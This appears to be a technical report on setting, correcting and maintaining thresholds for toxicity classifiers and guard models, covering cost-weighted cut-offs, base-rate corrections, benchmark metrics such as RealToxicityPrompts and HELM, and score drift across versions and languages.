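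In *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025) chose a threshold for OpenAI's moderation model by labelling 350 Reddit comments and testing thresholds from 0 to 1. They got the best F1, 0.68, at 0.5. Maximizing F1 amounts to flagging comments whose probability of being toxic is above half the best F1, here 0.34, so their choice treats a miss as about twice as bad as a false flag. That ratio is reasonable for counting toxic posts, though they didn't set out to choose one. For the rest of their analysis, they averaged the scores instead of using a threshold.

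### The thresholds people use

Published thresholds vary widely. Benchmarks for language models usually count a reply as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), a tool for cleaning datasets, keeps texts that score up to 0.5 by default. Nogara and colleagues put the usual range at 0.5 to 0.7, and mention a study of ethnic insults on YouTube that required 0.9 on the identity attack attribute. Weber and colleagues report that Jigsaw advised 0.7 to 0.9 for research, adjusted to the application.

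Weber and colleagues tested three thresholds on 1,592 reader comments from German online newspapers. Trained annotators, some of them professional moderators, had labelled 329 of the comments as hate speech. A comment counted as flagged if any of Perspective's attributes exceeded the threshold. The last two columns add up the mistakes, first with equal weights and then with each miss counted four times:

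| Threshold | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Cost, equal weights | Cost, miss × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 154 | 175 | 187 | 362 | 887 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 238 | 65 | 303 | 1,017 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 323 | 1 | 324 | 1,293 |

At a threshold of 0.8, in the middle of the range advised for research, Perspective flagged 6 of 329 hateful comments, yet its precision was 86% and its accuracy 80%. A program that flagged nothing would have been 79% accurate on the same comments.

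The best threshold depends on how misses and false flags are weighted. It is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.38 when a miss counts four times as much as a false flag. The newspapers' moderators were closer to the second case. They mainly wanted to avoid missing hate speech and could tolerate false flags, because people review all the comments anyway. Weber and colleagues therefore used the F2 score, a relative of F1 that gives misses four times the weight of false flags. By the moderators' standard, a threshold of 0.8 is worse than flagging every comment, which would give a weighted error total of 1,263.

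An even lower threshold would probably have suited them better. Of the 185 comments that scored between 0.38 and 0.5, 63 (34%) were hateful, well above the 20% at which flagging becomes worthwhile. Below 0.38 the average was 14%, so the best cut-off lies somewhere in that range. With this dataset's base rate of 21%, the conversion formula would have given a threshold of 0.49. That is too high, so the formula understates the probability of hate here, as it did for the UK tweets if their base rate was below 10%. The newspapers' definition of hate speech also covered things that Perspective's attributes don't, such as unconstitutional content.

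The labels matter too. Weber and colleagues suspected errors, so three annotators took a second look at the roughly 300 comments on which GPT-4o disagreed with the original label. They changed 201 labels, mostly from harmless to hateful. Among the comments between 0.38 and 0.5, the hateful share rose from 34% to 64%. With equal weights, 0.38 would now have beaten 0.5. (Checking only the comments on which GPT-4o disagreed favours GPT-4o in the comparison between systems, as the researchers acknowledge.)

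Choosing a better threshold had limited benefit for Perspective. With each miss counted four times, its best result was 887, where lower is better. A model trained on the newspapers' own comments scored 773, and GPT-4o with four examples in its prompt scored about 620 on the original labels. All of these systems date from 2024 or earlier, but a team whose best threshold still performs badly should expect more improvement from a different classifier than from further tuning.

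### The kind of text a threshold counts

Raising a threshold removes some kinds of text from the count faster than others. Strathern and Pfeffer studied the 5,000 most retweeted tweets from 2019 to 2021 that mentioned the account of Amber Heard, the actress who had accused her former husband Johnny Depp of domestic violence. They sorted the tweets into eleven classes of misogyny, of which four were explicit, such as insults and calls for violence, and seven were implicit, such as sarcasm and questioning her motives. Tweets that contained both kinds counted as explicit.

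| | Share of tweets | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit misogyny | 35.6% | 0.572 |
| Implicit misogyny | 30.3% | 0.493 |
| Other | 34.1% | 0.193 |

Explicit and implicit misogynistic tweets had similar average scores, both below the recommended threshold of 0.7, but their scores were distributed differently. Explicit tweets were most common above 0.7. Implicit tweets were spread almost evenly over the whole range, with somewhat more at the bottom than at the top. If they were spread exactly evenly, half would exceed 0.5 and 30% would exceed 0.7. A researcher who counts only tweets above 0.7 therefore gets mainly explicit ones, and could mistake a change in tone for a change in the amount of misogyny.

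One of the implicit tweets calmly thanked Heard for proving that nobody will ever take male victims seriously, and scored 0.28. A joke about an incident with Depp's bed scored 0.69. A threshold of 0.7 misses both, and a slightly lower one catches only the joke.

Some low scores in this study aren't mistakes by Perspective. Strathern and Pfeffer's classes are broad, and one of them, "demonstration of power", includes tweets that simply support Depp. Many readers wouldn't call such a tweet toxic or misogynistic. The sarcastic tweets, which averaged 0.356, are better evidence that a high threshold misses contempt.

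The choice of threshold can also change the findings when the numbers are small. Vidgen and colleagues studied the roughly 3,700 tweets that Ivan Lewis, a successful candidate, received during the UK campaign. Two scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.7, and the two thresholds gave different results for when he was under attack as well as how often. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, the 0.8 threshold and the recalibrated probabilities showed a similar pattern over time. Researchers who only need to count toxic tweets can avoid a threshold by adding up recalibrated probabilities, since 50 tweets with a 0.2 probability each should include about ten toxic ones. Adding up raw scores instead would greatly exaggerate the abuse.

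### What removal does to a discussion

The cost rule treats each text separately, but removing thousands of texts can change what a discussion is about, even if every removed text was toxic. Habibi and colleagues tried to measure this effect by simulating removal at different thresholds of Perspective's toxicity score, using 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of US users. A threshold of 0.8 removed 3% of the tweets, 0.7 removed 5%, 0.6 removed 7% and 0.5 removed 10%.

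To compare the discussion before and after removing tweets, they used a language model to turn each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, so that the tweets form a cloud of points in which those with similar meanings lie close together. They then used the Bhattacharyya distance to measure how much the cloud's centre and spread changed. This distance grew steadily as the threshold fell, but hardly changed when they removed the same number of tweets at random.

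The distance has no natural unit, so the researchers compared it with the effect of deleting whole topics, using a topic model that had sorted the tweets into 67 topics. Removing every tweet that scored above 0.8 changed the cloud about as much as deleting four topics chosen at random, although the four topics contained twice as many tweets. Nearly all of the change (96%) was a reduction in spread, as the filter mostly removed unusual tweets from the edges of the cloud. Insults against politicians were the most affected, but the filter also removed many of the tweets about racism, Trump and Black Lives Matter.

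The comparison with four topics is easy to misread, because no topic disappeared at 0.8. The measure also doesn't distinguish between losing a rare opinion and losing a rare slur. Twitter had already moderated these tweets, so the figures describe additional filtering. Still, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 removes more than three times as many political tweets, and the removed tweets are far from random.

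Habibi and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the tweets that scored above 0.5. The average score fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and the cloud changed less than when the tweets were removed. This advantage was larger at lower thresholds, where more of the tweets contained something besides the insult. But rewriting can leave abuse in place. In one of their examples, a tweet thanked the Auschwitz Museum for its "hospitality" toward Jews and then cursed them. The rewritten version replaces the curse with "I have strong feelings about this topic" but keeps the thanks, which mocks murdered people.

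### Guard models without a usable threshold

All of this applies less to some newer guard models, because moving their threshold barely changes what gets flagged. A reasoning guard writes out an argument before it gives its verdict, and its score is the probability it assigns to that verdict. By then, the argument has usually determined the verdict. After several sentences on why a reply is dangerous, the next word is almost certain to be "harmful".

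*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from GuardReasoner-VL, a guard model with 3 billion parameters that reads text and images, were at 0 or 1. So thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9 would flag practically the same texts.

Tied scores become a problem when the operator needs few false flags. Where harm is rare, even a 5% false positive rate would produce far more false flags than correct ones, so operators often set a limit, such as 1%, and raise the threshold until the guard meets it. Suppose a guard gives the same score, 1, to 800 of 1,000 harmful replies and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones. To get from 5% to 1%, the operator has to drop 40 of the 50 false flags, but any threshold high enough to drop them also drops the 800 correct flags. In Na's test, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its true positive rate at a 1% limit.

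Running the guard several times and using the share of "harmful" verdicts as the score probably wouldn't help much here. When Na drew fresh arguments for the same input, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases, so most texts would still score 0 or 1. Each run also took about ten seconds.

Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, produces a score in a single pass without generating text. Its probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average, and by 1.5 after a simple correction. When it abstained on the half of the cases it was least sure about, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%, which is what a site needs if it sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. Na tested only one reasoning guard, and did so to promote a competing design, but cites other work that found a similar loss of recall in reasoning models. Calibration on a benchmark also holds only where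 the share of harmful texts is the same as in the benchmark, so ResponseGuard's scores need the base-rate conversion too.

Even a smooth score needs a threshold suited to how often the guard runs. ResponseGuard can check a chatbot's answer after every sentence and stop it as soon as the score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, because each sentence is another chance for one. If each check had a 3% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, a harmless answer of ten sentences would have a 26% chance of being interrupted.

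A general-purpose language model that answers only yes or no gives the operator no threshold to adjust. In the German newspaper test, GPT-4o caught 68% of hateful comments with a precision of 52% when the prompt contained only the definition of hate speech. Adding one example raised the share caught to 77% and lowered precision to 47%. To make such a model stricter or more lenient, the operator has to change the prompt and measure both error rates again.

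## Turning flags into rates and rankings

A published rate such as "2.8% of the chatbot's replies were toxic" is usually a flagged share, which mixes correct flags with false ones. Writing b for the base rate:

flagged share = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)

The forum classifier from the first section has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.02. If 1% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, the flagged share is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99, or 2.78%. If the developers halve the toxic replies to 0.5%, the flagged share falls only to 2.39%, so the published rate drops by 14% when the real rate has dropped by 50%. A chatbot that never wrote anything toxic would still have 2% of its replies flagged.

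The flagged share can also be too low. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out the direction of the error for language models that grade other models' answers. In this report's terms, the flagged share is too high when the base rate is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), and too low when it is above. For the forum classifier, that point is 9.1%. The forum's base rate was 10%, close to that point, which is why its flagged share of 9.8% looked accurate. Most chatbots have base rates far below 9.1%, so the same classifier would overstate how often they are toxic.

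*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports a real case of this kind of luck. An open language model called Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, exactly the true share, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. If only 10% of the tweets had been hateful, the same error rates would have led it to label 28% as hateful.

### Correcting the flagged share

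If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the base rate. The flagged share equals FPR + b × (TPR − FPR), so

b = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Machine learning researchers call it the adjusted count. For the chatbot, (0.0278 − 0.02) / 0.78 gives 1% and (0.0239 − 0.02) / 0.78 gives 0.5%, which recovers the halving.

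The trouble is that nobody knows the error rates exactly. Here is what a flagged share of 2.78% implies if the true positive rate is 0.8 but the false positive rate is a little different from 2%:

| False positive rate | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.25% |
| 1.5% | 1.63% |
| 2% | 1.00% |
| 2.5% | 0.36% |
| 3% | −0.29% |

The last value is impossible. A classifier with those error rates would have flagged more than 2.78% of the replies even if none were toxic. If a team estimated the false positive rate from 200 harmless texts and the classifier flagged four of them, the team couldn't rule out any row of this table.

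Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give the variance of the corrected rate in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. If f is the flagged share among n replies, and the team has labelled m₁ toxic and m₀ harmless texts to estimate the error rates, the variance is

[f(1 − f)/n + b² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − b)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

Suppose the team scores 10,000 replies and has labelled 200 texts of each kind. If it treats the error rates as known, it will report 1% plus or minus 0.4 percentage points, but the full formula gives a margin of 2.5 points. About 97% of the variance comes from the last term in the square brackets, so scoring another million replies would barely narrow the margin, while labelling 5,000 harmless texts would cut it to about 0.65 points.

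Correcting a low rate therefore takes many harmless texts, unlike validating a classifier, which takes many harmful ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten texts of each kind, then using the rough error rates to divide the rest of the labelling budget. In the chatbot example, the best split would be about 35 harmless texts for every toxic one.

Medical researchers have run into the same problem. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The standard error is large mainly because the test's false positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

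A large sample doesn't fix this either. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, discuss a Spanish COVID-19 survey of 61,075 people in which about 5% tested positive. The test had an estimated true positive rate of 82.1%, but its false positive rate could have been anything from 0 to 3.5%. The share of people who had been infected could therefore have been anywhere from 1.9% to 6.1%.

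*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the whole calculation on many random resamples of the data. It resamples both the human-labelled texts and the models' answers, so the final interval includes the uncertainty in the error rates.

No correction can help if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked transaction agents in production and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations that contained defects. If a checker this weak flags one item in ten, the true share of defective items could be between 29% and 56%, though the paper gives that range only as an order of magnitude.

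### Comparing groups, months and models

The correction assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same on the texts being counted as on the texts used to measure those rates. This assumption often fails in comparisons. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that GLM, a language model used as a hate speech classifier, flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group.

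Suppose that 1% of the posts about each of two groups are hateful and that a classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts. If its false positive rate is 10.4% for posts about the first group and 3.6% for posts about the second, it flags 11.1% and 4.4% of the posts. Correcting both shares with a false positive rate of 3.6% gives estimates of 9.8% and 1%, an almost tenfold difference, although the true rates are equal. Correcting each group's share with its own error rates, as Edwards and colleagues advise, gives 1% for both.

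Much of GLM's disparity came from how the statements were worded. When only the group's name differed between sentences, GLM's excess false positive rate for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. That figure is the fairer measure of GLM's bias, but the correction requires the error rate on posts that people actually wrote.

Estimating toxicity over time from an earlier labeled sample requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, used Perspective to estimate how many comments on news topics were toxic in each week of 2022. They paid crowd workers to label a sample of comments from August 2021, then extrapolated to the later weeks. One option is to assume that the spread of scores among toxic comments and among harmless ones stayed the same, which keeps TPR and FPR fixed and leads to the Rogan-Gladen correction. The other is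 to assume that the chance that a comment with a given score is toxic stayed the same.

The choice makes a large difference when toxicity is rare. In the chatbot example, the flagged share fell from 2.78% to 2.39%. If the error rates stayed the same, toxic replies fell from 1% to 0.5%. If the chance of being toxic stayed the same for flagged replies (29%) and for unflagged ones (0.2%), toxic replies fell only to 0.89%. Wu and Resnick point out that the first assumption amplifies any change in the scores, sometimes until the estimate reaches 0 or 100%, while the second dampens it. A more accurate classifier narrows the gap between the two estimates. Wu and Resnick's own estimates varied with the method, but toxicity was consistently highest on YouTube (12.93%), followed by Twitter (9.39%) and Reddit (7.75%).

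Measuring a classifier's error rates once and using them to correct every language model's score can make comparisons between models less accurate. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, with language models grading answers to exam questions. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

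The reason is the denominator, TPR − FPR, or Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that can't tell the two kinds of text apart. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, and the judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

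Toxicity classifiers have the same weakness. In a test by Shen and colleagues, Perspective's false positive rate was almost three times as high for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5, so assuming the same rate for both would badly distort any comparison between them.

Fiedler got the best results with prediction-powered inference, which starts from human labels on a random sample of each model's own output:

estimate = toxic share in the sample + λ × (flagged share of all output − flagged share of the sample)

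The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the classifier is poor, so the estimate falls back on the human labels. Even this method overstated Gemma's lead, at 14.9 points. Lee and colleagues object that the method becomes biased when the labelled sample differs from the output under test, while Rogan-Gladen stays unbiased as long as the error rates still apply. A team that can label a few hundred replies from each model should prefer the method Fiedler favours, since it doesn't rely on error rates measured elsewhere. The team should also publish J for each model and make weaker claims where J is low.

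### RealToxicityPrompts

Most published toxicity figures for language models lack any such correction, and many come from a single benchmark, *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it from sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored the sentences with Perspective, drew 25,000 from each of four score bands (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on), and cut each sentence in half. The first half became a prompt for a language model to continue.

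About half of the full sentences therefore scored above 0.5, compared with 2.1% of the documents in the source collection. Usually only one half of a sentence was toxic, so only 22,000 of the prompts scored 0.5 or more. The rest count as non-toxic, though some encourage a toxic continuation by ending in an opening quotation mark or in words like "full of". This makes the benchmark a stress test, so its results don't show how often models produce toxic text in everyday use. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) reports very little toxicity when models did ordinary tasks.

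Each model writes 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Perspective scores them all, and two metrics summarize the scores:

- Expected maximum toxicity: take the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, then average these maximums over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

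On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50. The second figure is the share of prompts that produced at least one flagged continuation in 25, not the share of all continuations that were flagged. If every continuation has the same chance q of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in 25 is 1 − (1 − q)²⁵, which reaches 0.50 when q is 2.7%. Some prompts are riskier than others, so GPT-3's real flagged share was somewhat higher than 2.7%, but it may still have been far below 50%.

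Repeated sampling magnifies the classifier's mistakes in the same way. Here is the toxicity probability of a model that never writes anything toxic, if false flags strike at random:

| Continuations per prompt | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 39.7% |

With 25 continuations per prompt and a false positive rate of 1%, a clean model would look toxic on 22% of prompts if false flags were independent. In practice, false flags cluster on certain prompts, such as those that name a minority group, which lowers the figure. In the extreme case, where every continuation of 1% of the prompts is falsely flagged and no others are, the model looks toxic on 1% of prompts. But a false positive rate of 1% may be optimistic. When Gehman and two colleagues judged 100 texts by GPT-2, they agreed with Perspective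 on only 80%.

A worst-of-25 metric is still useful to a company whose users can press "regenerate" repeatedly, or that would face a scandal over one vile reply. But the results depend heavily on the number of continuations, as *Aya Model* (2024) warns. Under the equal-risk assumption, GPT-3's 0.50 would have been 0.43 with 20 continuations, 0.24 with 10 and 0.13 with five.

Published figures use different numbers of continuations under the same metric names. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) used 20. Gehman and colleagues themselves used only 10 for PPLM, a slow method of steering GPT-2 away from toxic text. The smaller number makes PPLM look better relative to the methods they tested with 25.

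HELM's main metric, the toxic fraction, avoids this. It is the share of all continuations flagged at a threshold of 0.5, so it doesn't grow with the number of samples. If the classifier has a false positive rate of 1%, a clean model scores 1%. HELM draws five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts.

The details of how a toxic fraction is calculated can still distort it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found that some models probably wrote the same continuation five times under HELM's settings. HELM counted identical toxic texts once but still divided by five, so a model that gave the same toxic answer five times would get a toxic fraction of 20% on that prompt, while a model that gave five different toxic answers would get 100%. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, also shows that rescoring old outputs reorders HELM's ranking.

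### When the ranking depends on the metric

Even with a perfect count, two reasonable metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose model A scores 0.55 on 10% of its outputs, model B scores 0.9 on 4%, and everything else they write scores practically zero. For the metrics based on several continuations, assume that every prompt is equally risky:

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Looks worse |
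|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share at 0.5 | 10% | 4% | A |
| Flagged share at 0.7 | 0% | 4% | B |
| Mean score | 0.055 | 0.036 | A |
| Toxicity probability, 25 continuations | 93% | 64% | A |
| Expected maximum toxicity, 5 continuations | 0.23 | 0.17 | A |
| Expected maximum toxicity, 25 continuations | 0.51 | 0.58 | B |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reverses the ranking, and so does drawing 25 continuations instead of five. With five, the ranking mostly reflects A's more frequent middling scores, but with 25, both models usually produce at least one high score, and B's is higher.

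Which model writes more toxic text depends on how likely a text at each score is to be toxic. Suppose 10% of model A's outputs score 0.55, 4% of model B's score 0.9, and the rest of both models' outputs are harmless. B is worse only if a text that scores 0.9 is more than 2.5 times as likely to be toxic as one that scores 0.55. If human readers object to 20% of the texts at 0.55 and 70% of those at 0.9, then 2% of A's output is toxic and 2.8% of B's. A team can estimate these rates by labelling a sample of texts at each score.

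Each way of summarizing the scores leaves something out. A flagged share counts scores of 0.51 and 0.99 equally and ignores those just below the threshold. A mean includes every score but doesn't show whether a few replies scored high or all of them scored low. A model that scores 0.036 on every reply has the same mean as B, though it has probably never produced an insult.

The fullest summary is a curve that shows, for every threshold from 0 to 1, the share of outputs that score above it. The mean score is the area under this curve. If one model's curve lies entirely below another's, that model has a lower mean and a lower flagged share at every threshold. The curves of A and B cross at 0.55, so their ranking depends on the threshold. A curve still doesn't show which prompts caused the high scores, and it includes all of the classifier's errors. For example, a model that expresses contempt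 politely will have a low curve because the classifier misses it.

Quantiles are a compromise between a single number and a full curve. The 95th percentile, for example, is the score that 95% of outputs don't exceed. *QuEst* (2025) applies quantile-based measures to the toxicity scores of eight language models' answers to 20,000 hostile prompts. These measures describe the worst outputs better than a mean does, but somebody has to choose the quantile, and that choice can reverse a ranking. At the 95th percentile, A scores 0.55 and B practically zero, but at the 97th, A still scores 0.55 and B scores 0.9.

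Leaderboards usually use one threshold. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of more than 40 safety and security tests for language models. One test takes 946 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, scores the completions with Perspective, marks a completion unsafe at a threshold of 0.5, and reports the percentage that are safe. If model A got 90% and model B got 96%, a buyer couldn't tell from those percentages that B's unsafe completions had the more extreme toxicity scores.

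The suite then averages this result with five other test results to get a safety and alignment score, and averages that score with seven others to get an overall score. If all tests count equally, the Perspective test makes up about 2% of the total, so a model could do much worse on it and its overall score would barely change.

Conversely, a few borderline texts can decide a close ranking. ChatGPT-4o scored 96.93 for safety and alignment, and DeepSeek's chat model scored 96.88. Each completion in the Perspective test is worth about 0.018 points of that score, so the two models would have swapped places if three of ChatGPT-4o's completions had scored 0.51 instead of 0.49. Publishing all 946 scores for each model would let a buyer draw the curves and check whether the order holds at a threshold of 0.7.

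## Keeping a threshold valid when scores shift

Someone who sets a threshold of 0.7 has tested it on one version of a classifier and one kind of text. If the vendor retrains the classifier, or a forum opens a German section, comparable texts can get different scores, and the same 0.7 then flags more or fewer of them. A score shift like this can come from a new model version, another language, another population of writers or different wording. (The next section deals with people who reword a text to get under the threshold.)

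### How a small shift changes the flagged share

The effect of a score shift depends on how many texts score close to the threshold. Suppose 30% of a forum's comments are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and a new version of the classifier lowers every score by 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, the forum stops flagging the comments that used to score between 0.50 and 0.55. Those are a quarter of the 30%, so the flagged share falls by 7.5 percentage points, even though the comments have not changed.

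For any small shift,

change in flagged share ≈ density of scores at the threshold × size of the shift

The density is the share of texts per unit of score near the threshold. Here it is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, so a score shift of −0.05 changes the flagged share by about 1.5 × (−0.05) = −0.075. A team can estimate the density in advance by dividing the share of texts that score within 0.05 of the threshold by 0.1. Shifts elsewhere on the scale don't affect the flagged share. For example, a new version that halves every score below 0.3 lowers the mean score but doesn't change the share of texts flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

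Few texts usually score near a strict threshold, so a shift in scores changes the flagged share by few percentage points, but the change can still be large compared with what the team was flagging. Suppose 1% of the forum's comments are spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.9, and another 0.5% score higher. A threshold of 0.85 flags 1% of all comments. If scores drop by 0.05, the same threshold flags 0.5%, half as many comments as before.

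The rule also gives the change in the false positive rate when applied only to harmless texts, and the change in the true positive rate when applied only to toxic texts. If harmless scores follow a bell curve and rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, a false positive rate of 5% becomes 6.1% and a rate of 1% becomes 1.3%, so the relative increase is larger at the stricter limit.

Reasoning guards like the one Na tested are an extreme case. Almost all their scores are 0 or 1, so a small shift in scores changes almost no verdicts. An update can still flip verdicts from 0 to 1, and the old scores can't be used to predict how many.

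### Old text, new scores

In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective to rescore the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which were first scored before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts, those scoring above 0.5, fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

The full sentences, from which the prompts came, shifted in the same direction:

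| Score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

Half of the sentences originally scored above 0.5, but only a quarter did after rescoring. To keep flagging half of them, a researcher would have had to lower the threshold to about 0.26.

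Even that wouldn't have restored the old labels, because some scores rose while most fell. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and the largest drops look like corrected mistakes. A prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and a question about developing an IoT product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Another 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic, and the largest rises were for slurs and compound swear words that the old version had missed. So the lower count doesn't show that Perspective had become more lenient.

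The 46% probably also overstates how much the scores of ordinary web text changed. The dataset was built to contain far more high-scoring sentences than the web does, and selecting texts for their high scores favors those the classifier scored too high (the regressional kind of Goodhart's law). A new version with different errors would give many of these texts lower scores even if its scores were no lower overall.

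Scores for other attributes shifted more than toxicity scores did. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the shifts with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement of scores that would turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.097 for toxicity, 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.189 for threat.

Shifting scores affected HELM's ranking because the benchmark adds language models over time and compares them with models it scored earlier. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its stored outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old. Of its 37 models, 13 got a different toxic fraction and 24 changed rank, so at least 11 changed rank only because other models' scores changed. Scores in the middle of the ranking were so close together that OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Microsoft's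 TNLGv2 7B lost two places although its own result stayed at 0.096. The least toxic models hardly moved.

Many papers also mix old and new scores by scoring their models' new continuations but keeping the dataset's published labels for which prompts are toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than they do when the prompts are rescored too, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the old "toxic" group contained thousands of prompts about things like football clubs, which rarely lead to toxic continuations and so lower the group's average toxicity.

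The rescoring also changed how detoxification methods compared. UDDIA, which adjusts a language model's word probabilities as it writes, had a published expected maximum toxicity (the average of each prompt's highest score) of 33.2%. A few months later, the same outputs scored 23.6%, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the difference. The UDDIA paper had also copied its competitors' results from an earlier paper instead of rescoring their outputs. When all the outputs were scored with the same version, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its competitors than in the published comparison, while DAPT, which trains a model further on non-toxic text, looked less toxic. Researchers comparing a new method with an old one should score both sets of outputs at the same time.

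### Updates without notice

Jigsaw told Perspective users that it couldn't announce every update and that scores might change without warning. Users also couldn't request an older version. *Whispering Experts* (2024), which tests a way to make language models less toxic, therefore replaces Perspective with a public classifier based on the language model RoBERTa. This classifier had the highest agreement with Perspective of the public classifiers the paper compared, with a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That agreement is still too low to compare the paper's results directly with older Perspective figures.

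Old scores also remain in datasets. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (2024) uses Perspective's severe toxicity scores for comments on Reddit and Wikipedia. The Reddit scores date from August 2023 to February 2024, while the Wikipedia scores came with an existing dataset and predate 2018. The paper acknowledges that scores for the same text change over time. Trends within one site may be sound, but a difference in score levels between the two sites could come from changes in the classifier, particularly as severe toxicity was among the attributes that changed most in the rescoring.

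The closure of Perspective doesn't end the problem of shifting scores. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) promised scores that would represent probabilities more accurately and be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". OpenAI's current moderation guide says the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that custom policies based on its category scores "may need recalibration over time". Scores can be more consistent and still change, so a company that set its thresholds in 2024 should still check them.

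OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists a dated version of the moderation model as available through the API, so users can request a fixed name instead of "latest". Its accuracy figures date from the model's release in September 2024, so they don't show how accurate the model is on newer kinds of text.

### The same threshold in German and English

A threshold can also fail when the classifier stays the same but the language of the text changes. Nogara and colleagues ran Perspective on 2.7 million random tweets from eleven European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 0.023 in the other countries. Among tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the median was 0.132 in German and 0.026 in Italian.

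To check whether German speakers were simply ruder, the researchers machine-translated tweets into English and scored the translations. In a random sample of 10,000 German tweets, the originals scored higher than their translations by a median of 0.085. For Italian tweets, the difference was close to zero. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a platform would have removed about ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations. Across all thresholds, the median increase in removals was about 430%.

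The gap between German and English scores probably doesn't come from translation software toning down insults. Italian tweets kept their scores when the same software translated them, and the gap appeared again when the researchers translated Italian tweets into German and English. Summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German than in English, although they contain few insults in any language. Ten exact values accounted for more than 10% of the German scores, which suggests a fault in the model. Nogara and colleagues ruled out umlauts as the cause but never found the real one.

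They also report that the gap grows with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9. Much of that correlation is arithmetic, because most of the English translations score near zero, and subtracting them leaves the German score almost unchanged. The tenfold difference in removals is better evidence that the gap affects the tweets a platform would act on.

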